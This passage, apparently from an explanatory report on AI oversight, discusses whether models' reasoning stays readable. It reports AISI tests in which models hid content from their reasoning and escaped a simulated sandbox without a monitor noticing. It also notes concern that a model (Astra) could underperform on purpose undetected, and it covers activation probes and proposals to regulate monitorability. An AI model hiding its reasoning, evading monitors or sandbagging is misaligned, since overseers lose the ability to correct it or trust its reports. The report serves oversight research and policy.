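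AISI also asked models to keep particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI's results come from models given explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release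 version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

These results weaken the hope that monitoring actions can make up for unreadable reasoning. OpenAI found that action monitors worked better on Astra than on its predecessors, but AISI's test suggests that this does not hold for every model or kind of misconduct.

### Could reading activations replace the text?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts any available evidence towards monitorability, not only text. So a model with hidden reasoning could still be monitorable if overseers could interpret its activations.

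Experiments from 2026 give some grounds for optimism. Wang and Reid followed a concept through the loops of Ouro, and Engels and colleagues could read most of what passes between DiffusionGemma's drafts. But in both models, training or design kept the hidden states close to words, and a model without that constraint could be much harder to read.

Overseers can also find a concept in a model's activations without being able to follow the model's plan. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses activations to estimate one chosen property, such as whether the reply will be unsafe. A probe can raise an alarm, but only about a property that somebody thought to look for. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident needed to know what the models were trying to do and why, and they had no list of possible answers in advance. A chain of thought can reveal a motive that nobody had thought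 of.

Bakker and Anwar found that their additional training stage helped both probes and text monitors predict unsafe responses. This suggests that the two methods can support each other, at least in models that still write out their reasoning. The finding doesn't show how probes would perform without that text.

The developers don't claim to have a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra's system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating, and expresses "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will work. Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. This is a limitation of present tools. The activations contain the information, and no theorem shows that they must remain unreadable.

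A company can fairly easily let outside investigators read transcripts, but to read activations they need access to the model's internals and tools built for that model. Even if activation reading worked well inside a company, outsiders might see less than they do now.

### Whether to regulate the design or the result

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company that adopted an architecture without a readable chain of thought would have to explain why. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not want an unconditional rule, because some training methods that reduce monitorability slightly might make models much safer in other ways.

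Others prefer a firm prohibition. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to jointly rule out the most dangerous forms of training. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, proposed that several laboratories commit to avoiding neuralese. A joint commitment is appealing because a company that avoids deeper hidden reasoning alone will lose business to its competitors if that reasoning makes models better or cheaper. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the passage does not specify the limit.

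Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to disclose their models' opaque serial depth before any agreement on a limit. They would report it for every model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models they use only internally. Outside evaluators would verify the reports but would not have to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. Companies could state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would avoid the difficulty with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4.

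Measuring depth can miss hidden communication between copies of a model, so Redwood would also like companies to describe how their agents communicate. A second proposed measurement compares how much a new method improves a model's ability without written reasoning with how much it improves the model overall. A disproportionate gain without written reasoning would suggest that the method moves reasoning out of the text that people can read.

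Companies would also run stress tests, in which researchers try to get a model to misbehave without revealing it in the chain of thought. In the mildest version, researchers ask the model to avoid being caught. In stronger versions, they optimise the prompt or fine-tune the model to hide its intentions. Fine-tuning guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would change that view.

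Some of this may become a legal duty. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns reporting of this kind into a filing to the EU's AI Office. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

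There is a good case for judging models by their measured monitorability instead of their design. Google's experiment reduced monitorability without changing the architecture, so a rule about loops or depth would not have detected the drop. A design rule can also be too strict. DiffusionGemma counts as very deep under a strict definition of readable text, yet monitors did about as well with it as with its left-to-right counterpart.

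However, measurement depends on having the right test at the right time. Vincent Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent before the system card came out. Good results on monitorability tests are also least trustworthy for the models that matter most, if OpenAI is right that it could not reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

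Depth is a cruder measure than tests, but a company can calculate it before training starts, when abandoning a design is still cheap, and a model can't influence the result. Under Redwood's proposal, a large increase in depth could trigger new tests to show whether the model had become harder to monitor.
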